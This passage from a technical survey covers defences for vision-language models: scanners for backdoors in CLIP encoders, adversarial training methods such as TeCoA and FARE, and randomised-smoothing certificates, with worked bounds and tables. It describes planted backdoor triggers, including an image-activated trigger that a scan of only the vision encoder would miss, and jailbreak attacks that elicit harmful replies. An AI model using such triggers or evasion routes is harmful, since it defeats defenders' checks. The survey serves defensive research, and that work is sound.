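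Text encoders raise the same problem. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers often reconstruct triggers in vision models, but methods for language are less mature. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a scanner for the text encoders of CLIP-type models. It searches for an embedding instead of a word, so it doesn't have to try every combination of words. On 3,600 models, its F1 score was 89.9%. It also found backdoor-like features that nobody had planted in OpenAI's official CLIP. To avoid false alarms, AMDET checks how the loss changes around each feature it finds, because the loss changes differently around natural and planted features.

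*InverTune* (2025) extends the search for image triggers to CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space. A backdoor in CLIP may not target a fixed class label, so the method optimises a mask and a pattern using both the image vectors and their alignment with text.

Scanning one part of a vision-language model can miss a backdoor in another. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes a language model with a planted text trigger, connected to an unaltered vision encoder. An image whose vectors resemble those of the trigger word can activate the backdoor. Scanning only the vision encoder would find nothing, so the defender would have to search the complete model, running the language model at every step.

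## The budgets that defenders train for and prove

If an attack changes a model's caption with a perturbation of 4/255, the minimal adversarial distance for that image is at most 4/255. A defender can sometimes approach the distance from the other side with a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below some size R can change the output. If d(x) is the distance for image x, then

**R ≤ d(x) ≤ ‖δ‖**

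where δ is any perturbation that changes the output. Both limits must refer to the same model, the same norm and the same definition of a changed output. Over a whole test set, the share of images that truly withstand a budget lies between the share with a certificate at least that large and the share on which every attack has failed.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack moves neither limit, since the search may have missed a harmful perturbation inside the budget. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, measured both sides for a CLIP encoder that they had protected with randomised smoothing, a method explained below that averages over random noise. They counted a photograph as protected if the cosine similarity between its original and perturbed vectors stayed above 0.5. The budgets are L2 norms, and the test set had 2,500 ImageNet photographs:

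| L2 budget | Certified | Withstood Auto-PGD | Withstood PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94.3% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | not listed | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | not listed | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| 8 | not listed | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| 16 | not listed | 0.6% | 34.2% |

For a typical photograph, the certificate ends just below 0.5 and the better attack first succeeds between 4 and 8. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example could be anywhere in between, a range of about ten to one. The last two columns also show that an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists within the budget. At a budget of 8, PGD failed on four photographs in five, but Auto-PGD failed on only one in twenty, so most of PGD's failures occurred because its search missed an example that existed.

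Xia and colleagues also trained a classifier on the protected encoder and report that its accuracy hardly fell under Auto-PGD, from 86.8% at a budget of 0.5 to 86.2% at 16. A budget of 16 exceeds the largest L2 norm possible at 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image, so this would be remarkable robustness, but the attack only pushed the encoder's vector away from its original value, not toward any wrong class. An attack on the class scores would be a much better test, and I expect it would lower accuracy more.

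### Adversarial training

Defenders who cannot prove anything about a model can still train it to resist the attacks they know. In adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put in its standard form, the defender looks for weights θ that solve

**minimise over θ the average of [max L(θ; x + δ, p, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]**

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described at the start of this report, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the defender runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the images PGD found. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

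PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the model is trained to resist the perturbations that PGD finds. This training doesn't certify that the model resists every perturbation, even within the budget used in training.

Choosing ε is a compromise because training for a larger budget lowers the score on ordinary images, as Qin and colleagues found on ImageNet. Most work on CLIP has used 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255.

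### TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP

Retraining a whole vision-language model this way takes a lot of compute, so most defenders retrain only the vision encoder and put it back into the existing model. They differ in what they train the encoder to preserve.

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, keeps perturbed images close to the right text. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training destroys CLIP's ability to recognise new categories because it breaks the alignment between images and text. TeCoA therefore compares the perturbed image's vector φ(x + δ) with a text vector tₖ for each ImageNet class, and minimises

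**−log [exp(cos(φ(x + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(x + δ), tₖ))]**

where y is the correct class. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) gives the original settings as two PGD steps, ten passes over the data and a budget of 1/255.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two weaknesses in this loss. It involves only the text vectors of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the encoder's response to everything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. If the encoder doubled the length of all its vectors, the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA's projector would receive inputs twice as large as those it was trained on.

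Their own method, FARE, uses no text or labels. It minimises

**‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²**

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder. This keeps the vector of a perturbed image near the one that the original encoder gives for the clean image, in length as well as direction. They also prove that the similarity between an image and any text changes by at most 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂/‖φ₀(x)‖₂. If training moves a vector of length 10 by 0.5, for example, its similarity to any text changes by no more than 0.1.

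FARE applies this loss only to CLIP's summary vector, although LLaVA reads the patch vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues report that including the patch vectors in training took more memory and brought no improvement, even though Mei and colleagues found that attacks on the patch vectors do more damage.

Malik and colleagues describe Sim-CLIP as also training on perturbed images while keeping the encoder's vectors close to CLIP's original ones. They tested a version trained at 4/255, which did slightly worse than FARE on most tasks.

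### What training costs and where it stops helping

Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA with their own settings so that they could compare it fairly with FARE. Both methods used ten PGD steps and two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's captioning score (CIDEr) on COCO and CLIP's average accuracy on 13 classification datasets that were not used in training:

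| Encoder and training budget | Captions, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | Classification, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

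FARE reduces performance on clean images much less than TeCoA does. At a training budget of 2/255, it lowers the captioning score by 5.6 points, compared with 17.1 for TeCoA.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Training FARE at 4/255 lowers LLaVA's accuracy by 8% on VQAv2 but by 26% on TextVQA, where the model has to read words in the picture. An encoder trained to ignore small changes probably also loses some fine detail. On satellite photographs, FARE lowers CLIP's accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%, slightly below TeCoA's 22.5%. FARE preserves CLIP's original vectors on images like those in ImageNet, but satellite photographs are evidently too different from them.

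Training at a given budget does not make a model safe from attacks within that budget. FARE trained at 2/255 loses half of its captioning score when the attacker uses exactly 2/255, and nearly three-quarters at 4/255. The score declines smoothly past the trained budget. Under the strongest attack that Malik and colleagues ran at 8/255, FARE trained at 4/255 kept about a sixth of its score.

The larger training budget also helped LLaVA against the smaller attack. Under attack at 2/255, LLaVA scored 57.1 with FARE trained at 4/255 and 53.6 with FARE trained at 2/255. OpenFlamingo did better with the smaller training budget, scoring 34.2 against 30.9, so neither matching the training budget to the expected attack nor exceeding it is reliably better.

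The defences do better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the model output six chosen sentences, testing each on 25 images with 10,000 steps per attempt. At 4/255, every attempt succeeded against ordinary CLIP, 2.0% succeeded against FARE trained at 2/255, and none succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255. They call those two encoders "completely robust", but 150 failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2%.

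Later methods have tried to further reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports generally higher clean accuracy than both TeCoA and FARE. Malik and colleagues argue that trying to stay close to CLIP's original vectors is what limits how robust an encoder can become. Their best encoders dropped that requirement and resisted attacks far better, but they were also adversarially trained on web-scale data, and the extra data may explain much of the improvement.

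### Training the rest of the model

Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial training to LLaVA's projector and language model, at a budget of 4/255. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this training lowered the average captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced the score to zero. With a robust encoder, it raised the score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 but lowered the clean score by 4 points. If the encoder's output is already badly wrong, it apparently contains too little usable information for the later parts of the model.

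Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, varied the training budget directly. (They are not the Lu and Pang of AnyDoor.) Their method, ProEAT, later renamed E²AT, trains the projector and the language model on perturbed images and prompts together. They measured LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary tasks and the success of two attacks designed to elicit harmful replies:

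| Training budget | Task accuracy | Success, first attack | Success, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 52.9% | 23% | 25% |
| 8/255 | 57.7% | 4% | 16% |
| 16/255 | 52.4% | 0% | 14% |

The undefended model's accuracy was 54.5%. Lu and colleagues conclude that 8/255 is the best compromise, but their evidence is weak. Elsewhere in the paper, the two attacks have success rates of 18% and 0% against what appears to be the same model, with the same 57.7% accuracy, and in another comparison 7% and 27%. The second attack's success rate therefore varies more between reports of what appears to be one setting than between the three budgets.

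The test attacks also have no pixel budget, because they supply new pictures, some containing typed text, instead of slightly altering existing ones. The falling success rates suggest that training on larger perturbations made the model more cautious in general, but they don't measure how large a perturbation it can withstand.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for almost any model, because it treats the model as a sealed box. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, give the certified L2 radius for two possible answers as

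**R = σΦ⁻¹(p)**

where p is the probability of the more common answer under the noise. This is the image radius from the discussion of Wang and colleagues' targeted attack, with the runner-up's probability set to 1 − p.

The formula follows from a worst case. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts all its noisy copies by δ. The vote is easiest to overturn when every image with answer A lies on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. If A has probability p, that boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, and a shift of that length reduces A's share to exactly half. A keeps at least half under any other arrangement, so no shorter perturbation can change the majority.

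Suppose the noise has σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale, or about 64 grey levels, and the model gives the same answer on 90% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. For a 224 × 224 image, dividing this radius by √150,528 gives the largest L∞ budget that fits inside it, 0.0008, or about 0.2/255.

Schlarmann and Hein's attack ruined most of OpenFlamingo's captions at 1/255, about five times the certified budget, and attacks on closed models commonly use nearly eighty times the certified budget. These attacks were run on models without smoothing, so they do not contradict the certificate, but they show that it covers only perturbations much smaller than those attackers use.

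The certificate covers more than the L∞ figure suggests, because the L2 ball also contains sparser changes. A radius of 0.32 includes any perturbation that changes up to about 6,600 of the values by one level each, or a single value by up to 81 levels.

More noise gives a larger radius only as long as the model still recognises the picture. The number of copies also limits the radius, because the defender has to use a cautious lower bound on p, estimated from a sample. At the usual 99.9% confidence, 100 copies that all receive the same label support a radius of 1.5σ, 1,000 support 2.5σ and 10,000 support 3.2σ. Covering 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image would take a radius of 12.2. Even if all 10,000 copies received the same label, σ would have to be 3.8, almost four times the full range from black to white.

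### Certificates for CLIP and multimodal models

A certificate for an encoder can serve several tasks at once. Xia and colleagues average the encoder's vectors over the noise instead of counting votes. If S is (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' vectors and the clean image's vector, then any perturbation of L2 size ε leaves a similarity of at least

**2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1**

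With c = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the similarity stays above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.24. An ordinary CLIP encoder reacts strongly to noise, so c is low and the radius is small. Adding a trained denoiser before the encoder and a correction step after it raised CLIP's average radius from 0.101 to 0.455 at σ = 0.5.

This guarantees less about a final answer when the competing answers are closer together. On a task with 50 ImageNet classes, the protected CLIP encoder had a certified accuracy of 72.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.0% at 1.0. When it had to choose the right caption for a COCO photograph from the whole test set, its certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 was only 19.6% at a radius of 0.125, because many captions are nearly interchangeable.

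Xia and colleagues consider certifying a complete multimodal language model too resource-intensive and difficult for now, so they put the smoothed encoder into LLaVA and attacked it instead. The smoothed encoder raised the share of correct captions under M-Attack at 16/255 from 1% to 63%. That attack can reach an L2 norm of 24, about 90 times the average certified radius at the noise level they used, so the certificate doesn't cover it, and the result is evidence of robustness only if the attack was strong. Malik and colleagues found that adding noise to the image also protects LLaVA well, but not against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

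*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies models that take several kinds of input against an attacker who may change a limited number of elements of each kind. The model classifies many random samples of the input, and the most common label becomes the prediction. For emotion classification in video, each sample contained 5 of 108 image frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. The attacker cannot change the predicted label if its share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2(1 − J), where J is the chance that a sample contains no altered element.

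When the attacker could replace eight frames of each kind, this method guaranteed a correct label for more than 40% of the videos. An earlier method that drew from both inputs together guaranteed none. At ten frames of each kind, the new method's share fell to zero, largely because of the sample size. J is then about 54%, so the required lead is 93 points, and 100 samples cannot establish a lead that large even if they all produce the same label.

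The tests covered emotion labels and the outlines of roads, and none of the models produced text.

### Certifying free text

Smoothing needs a vote, and two captions of the same photograph rarely match word for word. Seferis and colleagues therefore certify the category of a reply instead of its wording. A judge, usually another language model, sorts the replies to the noisy copies in one of three ways:

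- as harmful or harmless;
- as one of a fixed list of commands, such as a robot's "gripper-open";
- into groups of replies that mean the same thing.

The certificate then guarantees that the winning category stays the same within the radius, though the details of the reply can still change. In a long description, so many details may vary under noise that no group reaches half of the votes, and the method then returns no certificate.

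The judge also makes mistakes. If it errs at a rate e in both directions and q is the share of votes it reports for the winner, the true share is

**p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)**

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know e can safely use q in place of p, because p is at least as large as q when e is below one half and q is above one half.

This depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose the judge labels every harmless reply correctly but also labels 30% of harmful ones as harmless. If half the replies are harmful, it labels 65% of all replies as harmless, and the formula gives a positive radius when the true radius is zero. A defender can avoid this problem by certifying the model and the judge as one system. That guarantees only that the judge's verdict will not change, which is weaker but requires no assumption about the judge's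 accuracy.

They tested the first kind of sorting on LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5. The average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000. On four data-centre GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary reply. A rough certificate is therefore practical for a single question, though the delay would matter in a busy service.

### Guarantees in a single norm

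The usual objection to certificates is that they cover only perturbations measured in a specific norm. Brightening a whole 224 × 224 photograph by one level produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.5, almost five times the radius in the worked example, though nobody would notice the change. A slight rotation or a sticker in one corner can have an even larger L2 norm.

Seferis and colleagues accept this as a limitation of the whole field but reply that smoothing can extend beyond the L2 norm. Other researchers have adapted it to general Lp norms and to geometric changes such as rotation. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses mixtures of perturbation types. For each extension, someone must still specify the set of allowed changes in advance.

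A narrow guarantee is still useful. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had survived every earlier attack, but no future attack can succeed within the radius of a correct certificate, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. For vision-language models, the size of that radius seems to me a more pressing problem than the choice of norm, because even an attacker who stays within the L2 limit can usually use a perturbation many times larger than any that current proofs cover.
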